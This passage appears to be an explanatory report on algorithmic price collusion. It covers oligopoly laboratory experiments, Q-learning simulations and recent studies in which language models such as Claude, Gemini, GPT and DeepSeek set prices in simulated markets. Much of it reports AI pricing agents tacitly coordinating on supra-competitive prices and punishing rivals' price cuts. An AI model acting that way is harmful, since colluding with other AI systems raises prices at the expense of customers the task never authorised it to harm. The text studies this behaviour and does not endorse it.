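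Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran experimental markets with two, three, four and five sellers under the same rules. In the table below, the middle column comes from the example just given and the last column from their results.

| Sellers | Their joint profit at the competitive price, as a share of the monopoly profit | What sellers in the laboratory did |
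|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | Some pairs colluded |
| 3 | 75% | Usually produced about the competitive amount |
| 4 | 64% | Never colluded, and usually produced the competitive amount or more |
| 5 | 56% | The same as with four |

In experimental markets where sellers choose how much to produce, pairs manage to collude even though it raises their profits by only about 12%. Groups of four don't, although colluding would raise their profits by more than half, and in some of the larger groups the price fell almost to cost. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that several later experiments also found less collusion with more sellers, although in one that used managers, the difference between two sellers and three was too small to be reliable.

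Oechssler, Roomets and Roth extended the game to 1,200 rounds to test whether larger groups could learn to collude with more practice than a short laboratory session allows. Pairs gradually became more collusive, as an earlier experiment had found. None of the groups of four became permanently collusive, and on average they kept producing more than the competitive amount.

Sellers collude much more successfully when they can talk. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared groups of sellers who could communicate with groups who could not, in markets where sellers set prices for identical goods, as A and B do. Communication raised profits at every group size, and most in medium-sized groups. Pairs often do well without talking, so they have less to gain from it, while very large groups may struggle to sustain collusion even after talking. Normann (2012) reported in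 a seminar on the study that groups kept colluding after the experimenters had switched communication off.

In a later experiment, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, had groups of two, four and six sellers compete in a Cournot market, with or without non-binding written messages. Without messages, pairs colluded more easily than larger groups, but when sellers could write to one another, group size made no significant difference. This also makes the record of prosecuted cartels harder to interpret, because two sellers who can collude silently have little reason to risk a meeting. An industry with very few sellers may therefore have high prices but no cartel cases.

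Prices also depend on what sellers say to one another. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that sellers raised prices only slightly when they could exchange hard information, but raised them a lot when they could exchange soft information, which nobody can verify. Sellers who risked a penalty for price-fixing spoke less openly about prices, and *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* links less explicit talk to lower prices.

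### The same number of rounds in Perth

Between April 2009 and August 2012, Perth's four major retailers set prices about 1,200 times, as often as the laboratory's groups of four chose their output, but only the retailers ended up moving together. They had a leader large enough to withstand months of being undercut, whereas volunteers in a laboratory start as equals, so nobody has an obvious claim to go first. The retailers could also tell at once whether everyone had followed a simple rule, which was to raise prices on Thursday and then cut them by two cents a day. They were permanent companies, and many of their stations had been raising and cutting prices in cycles for years. NASDAQ had far more dealers, but they too had a simple rule that they could check on a screen.

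The rule of thumb that four sellers are too many to collude in silence therefore seems to hold only when the sellers are equals and have no leader or shared habit. AI powers might well be unequal, and the largest could accept losing some ground while it taught the others a rule. Unlike the volunteers, they would probably also be able to talk, and if so, the experiments give people little reason to feel safer with six powers than with two. If Normann's result carries over, stopping the powers from talking later would not be enough to make them compete.

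## Whether simple learning algorithms discover collusion on their own

Perth's petrol retailers took three years to learn to move their prices together, and their managers could see what they stood to gain. Software now sets many prices, and some of it learns from experience. Since 2020, economists have run simple learning programs in simulated markets with profit as their only aim, and prices have often settled well above the competitive level. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. Economists still disagree about which explanation matters more.

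### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can meet and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the immediate profit from charging that price in that situation, plus all later profits at a discount.

Suppose A hands its pricing to such a program, and a situation is the pair of prices that A and B charged last week. The program finds the right row, charges the price with the highest estimate and sees what it earns. Then it corrects the one cell it has just used:

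new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this week's profit + δ × best estimate in next week's row).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one week's experience moves the estimate. Say that α is 0.15, the discount factor δ is 0.95 and both sellers charged $10 last week. A's estimate for charging $10 again is $6,000, the highest in its row. Both sellers charge $10 again, and A earns $400. Next week's row is therefore the same, so the new evidence is 400 + 0.95 × 6,000 = $6,100, and the estimate rises to 0.85 × 6,000 + 0.15 × 6,100 = $6,015. If both keep charging $10, the estimate rises towards $8,000, which is what $400 a week for ever is worth at that discount factor.

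The program has no model of the customers or of B. But if B tends to answer a price cut with a low price, the estimates in the row that follows a cut will fall, which lowers the estimate for cutting. The table can therefore come to reflect the threat of B's retaliation, even though nobody has described it to the program.

A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never correct a bad estimate for another price. So these programs also explore, meaning they sometimes pick a price at random. In many experiments, the chance of a random price starts at 100% and fades as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. If β is 0.00001, the chance is still 37% after 100,000 periods and falls to 0.02% after 850,000.

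### The standard test market

Many later studies copied the market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020, in which two similar products each cost $1 to make. Each customer buys from one seller or from neither. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1).

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the 0.25 for how different they are. As that second number shrinks, customers switch more readily to the cheaper seller. The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand. For a hundred customers, the formula gives these results:

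| Both charge | Customers who buy | Each seller earns | Customers gain | Collusion index Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive price) | 94 | $22 | $72 | 0 |
| $1.77 | 83 | $32 | $45 | 0.86 |
| $1.93 (monopoly price) | 73 | $34 | $32 | 1 |

At $1.77, each seller has an incentive to cheat. If it cut its price to about $1.60 for one period, its profit would rise from $32 to $35, while its rival's would fall to $23.

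### A price cut and what followed it

Calvano and his co-authors gave their programs fifteen possible prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program remembered only the last period's prices, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and ended a session once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, sessions took 850,000 periods on average.

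The average Δ ranged from 70% to 90% across these combinations. In the most closely studied setting it was 85%, which corresponds to both sellers charging about $1.77. In about half of those sessions, each program's pricing was the best possible response to the other's. In the rest, the average program gave up only a fraction of a percent of its profits.

Calvano and his co-authors also tested directly whether the programs punished price cuts. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it choose freely again. The other program cut its own price in the next period. When both had been charging $1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about $1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Prices then climbed back, usually over five to seven periods. The program forced to cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut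 was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Two details of the programs' response to a forced price cut are hard to explain as a simple drift back to the usual price. After a small cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period before raising their prices again. And the program that had been forced to cut often kept its price low once it was free to choose, although its rival's last price had been high, as it would if it had learned that the rival would cut in response. The programs never learned a grim trigger. They explored at random so often that one accidental cut would have trapped both in a permanent price war.

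They also checked what happened when threats could not work. Programs without memory could not tell that anyone had cheated, and their Δ was only slightly above what the coarse price grid produces by itself. When the discount factor δ fell to 0.35, Δ fell to 16%, and the grid could account for 12 of those 16 points.

Markets with three sellers reached a Δ of 64% and those with four reached 56%, whereas groups of four people in laboratory markets generally fail to collude without talking. Each program's table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four, so the programs explored their tables far less thoroughly. When the three-seller programs had more time to explore, their Δ rose to about 75%. Unequal costs, which make agreement harder for people, lowered Δ only to 71% even when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's. Δ fell below 60% when a third seller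 entered and left the market at random, and the punishments became so mild that cheating was often profitable.

### Learning that takes a century

If sellers changed prices every hour, 850,000 periods would last 97 years. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a detailed critique of this kind of experiment, found "no immediate reason for alarm". The published version argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals.

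At a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 per period, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of its face value, so a seller who discounted that way would give no weight to an understanding that took 850,000 periods to reach. A δ much closer to 1 would suit hourly prices better, but Calvano and his co-authors found that profits start to fall as δ approaches 1, and attributed this to a known weakness of Q-learning.

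Den Boer and his colleagues also objected that the experiments make both sellers use the same program. A real firm chooses its software, and if its rival is running Q-learning, it may do better with something else, especially while the rival is still charging random prices. Calvano and his co-authors showed that a clever opponent could gain very little from their programs after training, but they left open how much it could gain during training.

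Firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them, as developers train programs to play chess. But unlike a chess program, which can use what it has learned against any opponent, a colluding program has adapted to one partner. When Calvano and his co-authors paired finished programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. Δ then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, so the earlier training still helped somewhat.

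It's also unclear how many firms use Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, found little evidence that it is important or widespread in pricing.

### High prices by mistake

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) tested learning programs in nearly the same market as in the first section, where two sellers with a cost of $2 faced customers who would pay up to $10. The programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so threats could have no effect. Across 100 runs, the price still settled at a median of $8.34, a Δ of 0.79, and never settled below $5.06.

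These programs learned only from the prices they charged. Each started with estimates higher than any price could earn, so it tried one price after another until all its estimates had fallen. Suppose A tried $7 when B was charging $6.50. A sold nothing, so its estimate for $7 fell. Later both happen to charge $8.34, and each earns $317. A would now earn $500 by charging $7, but its estimate for $7 is still low from the weeks when B was cheaper. Only charging $7 again would correct it, so both programs keep charging $8.34.

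Asker and his co-authors then let the programs learn from prices they had not charged. After each round, the program received the rival's price and calculated what every other price would have earned against it. A program that had just charged $8.34 would calculate that $8.24 would have nearly doubled its profit. All 100 runs ended at $2.13, the competitive price on their grid, after about 105 rounds.

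Most real software would probably fall somewhere between the two. A shopkeeper who sells 50 units at $8 can tell that she would have sold at least 50 at $7.90. Asker and colleagues gave a program this rule without letting it see the rival's price or the demand formula. If it had sold 50 units at $8 and its estimate for $7.90 implied sales of 17, it raised the estimate. This reduced the price far more than random exploration did, and took less computing. Adding sellers also lowered the price, and with five it showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

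When the programs had a memory and cared about future profits, even those that learned from every price ended above the competitive price, though well below the others. Some of that gap came from the threat of lower profits after a price cut, but a good part of it also appeared in versions without memory, which cannot punish a cut. Asker's results support Calvano's finding that programs can learn threats, but suggest that threats only partly explain the high prices.

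The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also blamed faulty learning. According to the summary of their 2023 paper in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the programs reach prices that look collusive because they explore imperfectly, and their sophistication matters little. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion.

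Calvano and his co-authors, however, found that Δ tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, and that each program's strategy was then more likely to be the best response to the other's. The two findings may be compatible, because exploration in Calvano's experiments always died away. Continued random pricing disrupts coordination between the programs, but once it stops, they can settle into a pattern, whether that pattern rests on a threat or on an earlier mistake. *Learning to Charge More* shows mathematically that prices can lock in above the competitive level once exploration ends.

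### Mistakes that move together

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains why pricing programs can make correlated mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, one would expect some programs to happen to find the profitable price cut. The programs in the paper have no memory of earlier prices and keep a single estimate for each price.

Suppose A and B can charge only $10 or $9. Each earns $400 if both charge $10 and $350 if both charge $9. A seller alone at $9 earns $700, and the other earns nothing. The $9 price is better whatever the rival does, so two well-informed sellers would always choose it. The programs can go round in a cycle:

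- Both charge $10. Each learns that $10 earns about $400, and an occasional experiment with $9 earns $700.
- One program's estimate for $9 overtakes its estimate for $10, and it switches. Its rival soon switches too.
- Both now charge $9, and their estimates for it fall towards $350. If A went back to $10 alone, it would earn nothing, but it rarely tries $10, so its estimate is still close to the old $400.
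- Both go back to $10 at nearly the same time, which makes the outdated estimate true again.

Banchio and Mantegazza called this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but each one's profits depend on what both do, so their errors become correlated. The coupling happens when a program updates its estimates more slowly for prices it rarely charges. If it updates every estimate at the same speed, the cycle disappears and the programs learn to avoid the inferior price. The same process can divide a market without any threat. In a model of advertising auctions, the programs learned to bid for different keywords, much as A and B could each keep to their own half of the town.

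### Faster learners in 2026

Q-learning is slow partly because its table treats $1.77 and $1.78 as unrelated labels. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same test market. One neural network estimates how profitable each price will be, and another uses those estimates to choose prices. What the program learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. The program explores more when the best price is less clear. It also maximizes average profit, so it needs no discount factor.

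Frick's main result is that two such programs can reach high prices supported by punishment within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In the successful runs, when one program cut its price for one period, the other lowered its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to their former level. In one run that Frick examined closely, small cuts did not end the high prices, but after larger cuts the programs settled near the competitive price.

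The algorithms did not always succeed, though. Frick forced price cuts at the end of 100 runs, and 36% of the cuts were unprofitable. This percentage is hard to interpret, because it was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a seller had little to gain from a cut even if nobody would punish it. The average Δ after 50,000 periods was about 30%, below the 40% that sellers would get by choosing permitted prices at random. About one run in ten exceeded 50%. With three sellers the average was about 25%, and four sellers needed around 100,000 periods before punishment deterred a sizeable share of cuts.

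Frick answers part of den Boer's objection, because the programs learned in far less than a century and had no built-in economics. The results also show that programs can learn quickly without learning reliably. Most of the tested price cuts were profitable, though usually by only hundredths of a percent, which may be too little for a firm to notice.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimization, which belongs to a family of methods that developers use to fine-tune large language models. It reached a Δ above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. But it did this by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so any rival could easily exploit it by undercutting.

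Algorithms may be even quicker if they have some training first. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments from the same year in which Q-learning, another simple learning method and language models reached high prices much sooner when they started with pre-trained strategies.

### Sellers who leave their rivals out

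Many firms set prices more simply. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the best price according to the curve, and repeat as new sales come in. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied sellers who do this without including their rivals' prices in the estimate.

Suppose A and B sell goods that cost nothing to make, and each would have 100 customers a week if both charged zero. Each seller loses ten customers for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains five for every dollar its rival adds. The competitive price is then $6.67 and the monopoly price is $10.

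If B's price stays fixed while A varies its own, A correctly learns that it loses ten customers for each dollar it adds to its price. But if B's price happens to rise and fall with A's, A loses only five customers for each added dollar, because five others switch to it from B. A then estimates from its fitted curve that its best price is $10, the monopoly price. B makes the same mistake, though neither has threatened the other or tried to cooperate.

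For this to happen, their prices must move together. Baek and her co-authors proved that they often will, even if the sellers start by charging random prices independently. If both start too low, both learn to raise their prices, and if both start too high, both cut them. These shared movements make their prices correlated, and the correlation persists. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting points lead to prices above the competitive level. If both start with the same average price, and it is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, they can end at the monopoly price. High prices also appeared quickly in simulations based on Boston's rental housing market, with varied apartments and a more realistic demand curve.

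Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that sellers would keep ignoring their rivals' prices. In their model, sellers who do so end up at the competitive price if they keep varying their own prices enough. With less variation, the outcome depends on luck. Three simulated runs under identical conditions ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and somewhere in between. But a seller who tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one who ignores them, so each seller does best to track them. The presence of a seller who does this brings the market to the competitive price.

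Wu and Zeevi assume that even these better-informed sellers consider only the next sale, which rules out punishment. Their result therefore shows that knowing about rivals corrects the mistake, but not that informed sellers who plan ahead would compete.

High prices can also arise without threats or poor learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) attributes them to firms committing to a way of responding when they install pricing programs. Suppose 100 customers a week will pay up to $10, the cost is $2, and A's program looks for the single price that has earned the most on average. B charges $10 in half the weeks and $5 in the others, at random, and never reacts to A. If A always charged $4.99, it would win every customer and earn $299 a week. At $9.99 it wins them only in B's expensive weeks but earns about $400 a week on average, so it settles there, having correctly learned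 its most profitable price against B. B earns $300 in each cheap week, or $150 a week on average. Both earn more than they would at the competitive price.

### What the cause of a high price predicts

Customers lose the same amount whether a threat or an outdated estimate keeps the price high. In the standard test market, a hundred customers together lose $27 when the price rises from $1.47 to $1.77, while the two sellers together gain $20. At the $8.34 price in the market that Asker studied, customers gain $1.66, compared with the $8 they would gain if the price were equal to cost.

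Calvano's group later called collusion genuine when punishment sustains it and spurious when the programs have merely missed a profitable price cut. The distinction matters because the two kinds respond differently to changes in the market.

| What changes | If punishment holds the price up | If a learning mistake holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| One seller starts testing lower prices | It meets retaliation and stops | It finds that a cut pays, and the price falls |
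| Sellers can no longer see each other's prices | Cheating is harder to detect, so the price may fall | The price may stay high, since the sellers were not watching each other anyway |
| Sellers stop caring about future profits | The price falls | Nothing need change |
| Better software replaces the old | The price can stay where it is | The price probably falls |

The last row bears most directly on AI powers. If learning mistakes caused all the high prices in these experiments, people could expect more capable systems to compete harder, because they would be better at spotting profitable price cuts. Asker and his co-authors removed much of the problem just by building in the fact that demand slopes downward, which they expected any sophisticated pricing program to take into account. But greater capability would not bring down prices that are kept high by a punishment that makes cheating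 unprofitable, because a seller that is better at predicting the price war has less reason to start one.

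## Whether language models collude when they set prices

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no information about markets, large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are trained on vast amounts of text, including textbook chapters on cartels and price wars. They can also follow instructions in plain English, so a firm can have one set its prices just by describing the job.

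In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first posted in 2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 run two sellers in Calvano's test market for 300 rounds. Each seller was instructed to maximize its long-run profit, in a prompt (written instructions to the model) that did not mention coordination. Each also had a record of recent rounds and its own short notes on its plans and what it had learned. The sellers could not communicate, yet their prices soon rose above the competitive level.

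Small, apparently harmless changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose, but prices stayed above the competitive level with every version. Fish and her co-authors also analysed the sellers' notes and concluded that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. But a model's written reasons don't always match what produces its answer, so the notes alone are weak evidence.

### Four sellers and four models

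In most of these experiments, every seller ran the same model, but competing firms may well buy their pricing tools from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) therefore compared Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. Lee used the cheapest version of each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

The market was Calvano's, but with four sellers, which makes the competitive price $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. For every hundred customers, each seller earns about $8 a round at the competitive price and $20 at the monopoly price. A seller that cheated by cutting its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the others kept theirs would earn $34 that round, and each of the others would earn $8.

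The prompt contained each seller's cost, the number of sellers, and an instruction to maximize the seller's long-run profit. It did not include how customers respond to prices. Each seller saw the last 20 rounds and its own latest notes. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, ran each one 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds of each run. The table shows the four markets in which every seller ran the same model.

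| All four sellers run | Average opening price | Average final price | Collusion index Δ | Runs that settled, of 20 | A hundred customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $2.50 | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 | $50 |
| Gemini | $3.00 | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 | $24 |
| DeepSeek | $2.74 | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 | $86 |
| GPT | $1.87 | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 | $29 |

At the competitive price the hundred customers would gain $102, and at the monopoly price $36.

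Claude sellers agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it, and 17 of their 20 runs ended with profits close to a monopolist's. DeepSeek sellers undercut one another a cent at a time in half their runs until the price was near the competitive level, and in the other half they settled between $1.60 and $2.20.

GPT's index was negative because its sellers charged too much, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted to about $3, far above the monopoly price, and most customers stopped buying. The sellers' notes contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay close to the others, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Customers ended up worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

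Gemini sellers made a similar mistake in four runs, keeping their opening price of $3.00. Under the demand formula, only about 7% of customers buy at that price, and each seller earns about $3. A seller that cut its price to $1.80 would have earned about $54 in the next round. Yet in their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

### What happens to a seller that undercuts

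As the previous section explained, prices can stay high because sellers punish cuts or because nobody has found a profitable cut. Lee recorded what sellers did when a rival first undercut them by at least a cent, rather than forcing a seller to cut its price as Calvano and his co-authors did.

| Chance that the undercut seller lowers its price in the next round | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | GPT |
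|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 2–30 | 54% | 51% | 63% | 23% |
| Rounds 31–200 | 18% | 22% | 31% | 30% |

Claude and Gemini sellers often responded to a rival's price cut while prices were still moving, but rarely did once prices had settled. About two-fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price after round 30. Many of the late undercuts were probably only a cent or two, so a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. Even so, the threat of retaliation behind these high prices looks much weaker than the one Calvano's programs learned.

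An empty threat can keep prices high as long as no rival tests it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a rival did. In the paper's main market, as in A and B's, the cheapest seller wins every customer. A language model that saw the full price history competed against an algorithm that learned from what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced a step or two below the model's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the model abandoned its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about half the maximum allowed.

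When both sellers in this market were language models that saw the full price history, however, customers kept only 15% of the total gain from trade. They would have kept all of it if the price had equaled cost. Most of the standard learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested against one another ended near the competitive price. In this setting, customers did worse with language models than with simpler software.

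It is unclear whether more careful reasoning would correct such prices. Bichler and his co-authors also ran two sellers on GPT-5.6 Terra, a more recent OpenAI model. With reasoning off, both sellers charged the maximum in almost every round and split the profit equally. With moderate reasoning, they still earned about 90% of the monopoly profit together, but one seller took 96% of that profit. These were single runs, so they show only that reasoning doesn't always restore competition.

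### Why mixing the models did not reliably help

A model should find it easier to predict a copy of itself than a different model, so Lee expected less collusion in markets that mixed models. The average Δ was lower in mixed markets (0.31) than in markets where every seller used the same model (0.40), but chance could easily explain the gap. The effect of mixing depended on which models were present.

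| Sellers | Δ | Average Δ of these models in their own markets | A hundred customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $57 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $46 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $81 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | $92 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | $96 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | $98 |

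Most of the pattern comes from the first 30 rounds. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, whoever their rivals were. Prices fell for a while, and then the Gemini and Claude sellers mostly stopped changing theirs. Because Gemini started high, its markets tended to settle at a higher price. In markets with both Claude and DeepSeek, DeepSeek kept cutting its price early on, and Claude followed it down before settling.

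In the market with one seller of each kind, customers gained $98 of the $102 they would have gained at the competitive price. This is the best evidence in Lee's study that variety protects customers, and the effect was almost the same on both days of data collection. Evidence for the other mixtures is weaker. None of the seven differences was statistically significant in Lee's main test after adjusting for seven comparisons, and the effect of mixing Gemini with GPT reversed from one day to the next.

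Some of the benefit to customers also came from GPT's poor pricing. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled on steady prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without one. GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices towards their rivals', and the rivals treated these changes as signals and responded. Customers gained when this confusion lowered prices, but they would lose that protection if OpenAI made the model better at pricing.

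### Why the seller that raised the price earned less

In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged $1.79. With a hundred customers, that six-cent difference was enough for each DeepSeek seller to earn about $19 a round while each Gemini seller earned $15. When DeepSeek sellers faced one another, they earned only about $11. DeepSeek sellers profited from Gemini's high price by staying just below it, and Gemini sellers seldom retaliated.

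Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. (Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each kind, but Claude's figure there is slightly higher than DeepSeek's.) Theories of price leadership predict that the leader will earn less than its followers, because it loses customers to them. BP also lost customers this way in Perth, but it found ways to limit the loss. Gemini sellers kept losing customers for the rest of the 200 rounds.

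Bichler and colleagues saw the same division of roles in a market with two language models that were set up differently. One charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 rounds. The other matched it two-thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time, which earned it 66% of the profit. The price stayed high because the first seller never responded to the undercutting. For customers, a rival that cuts its price by one step is hardly better than one that doesn't cut it at all.

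### Sellers with different patience or information

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that collusion between language models breaks down easily when the sellers differ. The researchers used the two-seller version of the test market and an open 32-billion-parameter model built from DeepSeek's technology. They ran each setup ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Each prompt included a discount factor δ, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that considered only the current round.

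In the table, the last column uses the test market's demand formula to estimate the collusion index if both sellers charged the average price.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.9 |
| Both patient, but one uses a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 0.9 |
| One patient, one not | $1.62 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.4 |
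| Neither patient | $1.47 | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows that sellers who raise the price by 7% or 10% already capture between a third and a half of the extra profit a monopolist would make, so the collusion looks less fragile than it does from the percentages alone.

Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of unequal information by proposing that a seller who can't see its rival's prices may not notice a cut. Suppose B has a probability ρ of detecting a cut by A, and starts a permanent price war if it does. With the profits from the first section, A will stay at $10 if δ is at least 1/(1 + ρ). If B detects half of all cuts, this threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67. But a seller with a δ of 0.95 will stay at $10 even if its rival detects just over 5% of cuts, so this theory doesn't explain why prices fell so far in the experiment.

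In a run that Keppo and his co-authors examined closely, the sellers seemed to have trouble agreeing on a high price in the first place. The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60. The other tried a higher price, got no response, and then undercut the first seller at $1.55. The missing information may have kept the sellers from finding a common high price, but it would protect buyers less if the sellers had another way to find one.

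When researchers paired a language model with a Q-learning program already trained against a copy of itself, the two did not coordinate and never settled within 1,000 rounds. Prices ended about 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if it was still learning. Keppo and his co-authors conclude that the two kinds of seller can't interpret each other's signals. However, Calvano's trained programs also lost most of their extra profit when they met an unfamiliar partner of their own kind, and a Q-learning program can learn little in 1,000 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show that different kinds of software can never collude.

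Keppo and his co-authors also tested markets with more sellers, all patient. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so this understates how far prices rose above it. The comparison below uses the competitive price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Competitive price for that number | Increase over it | Approximate Δ |
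|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 0.9 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 0.6 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | 0.4 |

Three sellers charged $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three, though the match may be partly luck because $2.00 is a round number. Four sellers took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled. The figure for five is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, but four language models still captured more than half of the possible extra profit, which most groups of four people in laboratories do not.

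When the researchers repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, and the price fell to $2.00 when one of them was impatient. Keppo and his co-authors regard this as further evidence that differences between sellers weaken collusion. But the monopoly price for two sellers is $1.92, so the patient pair charged more than a monopolist would, much as Lee's GPT sellers did. By the demand formula, Δ would be only about 0.1 for the patient pair and close to 1 for the mixed pair. The impatient seller lowered the price for customers and probably raised the sellers' total profit.

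### Forcing some sellers to compete

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting their costs. In nine runs with two GPT-4 sellers, output sometimes fell to half the competitive amount. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and prices sometimes reached twice that level.

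Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this was deliberate restraint. GPT-4 found the most profitable output when it faced a seller that always produced the competitive amount, and it invested close to the best amount in every setting. Two sellers that made the best response to each other would have returned to the competitive output within a few rounds from any point in the experiments. But GPT-4 might still miss the best output against another learner whose output keeps changing. Deshpande and Jacobson did not force a seller to increase its output to see whether the other would punish it, so they can't settle whether the restraint was deliberate.

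Sellers in their market also gain an unusual amount by restricting output. Customers spend the same total amount at any price, so if the sellers halve their output, the price doubles, their revenue stays the same and their production costs fall by half. Joint profits keep rising as output shrinks, so no price maximizes them.

Deshpande and Jacobson then tested a remedy in a market of five unequal sellers, whose normal shares ranged from 35% down to 5%. When all five ran on GPT-4, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger sellers produced less than the competitive amount, while the smallest produced more and at times earned over twice its competitive profit. As the remedy, the researchers replaced the largest seller, or the two largest, with programs that always chose the most profitable output given what the others had produced in the previous round.

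The simpler market from the laboratory experiments shows why this works. Suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units on sale, each unit costs $1, and two sellers limit themselves to 25 units each, earning $1,225 apiece. A seller who plays a best response will instead produce 37 units, which raises its own profit to $1,369 and cuts the other's to $925. The other seller then has reason to produce more too, because its restraint now benefits its rival. A seller that always takes the best immediate profit behaves like one with a δ of 0, so promising future restraint cannot win its cooperation.

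When the largest seller was replaced, prices moved towards the competitive level. When the two largest were replaced, which together held 60% of the market, prices almost reached that level, and even the remaining GPT-4 sellers behaved competitively. Each setup was run only three times, but the result supports the idea that people would have to control the strongest rivals but not every one. Deshpande and Jacobson acknowledge that enforcing such a rule in a real market might be difficult.

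### Changing the instructions

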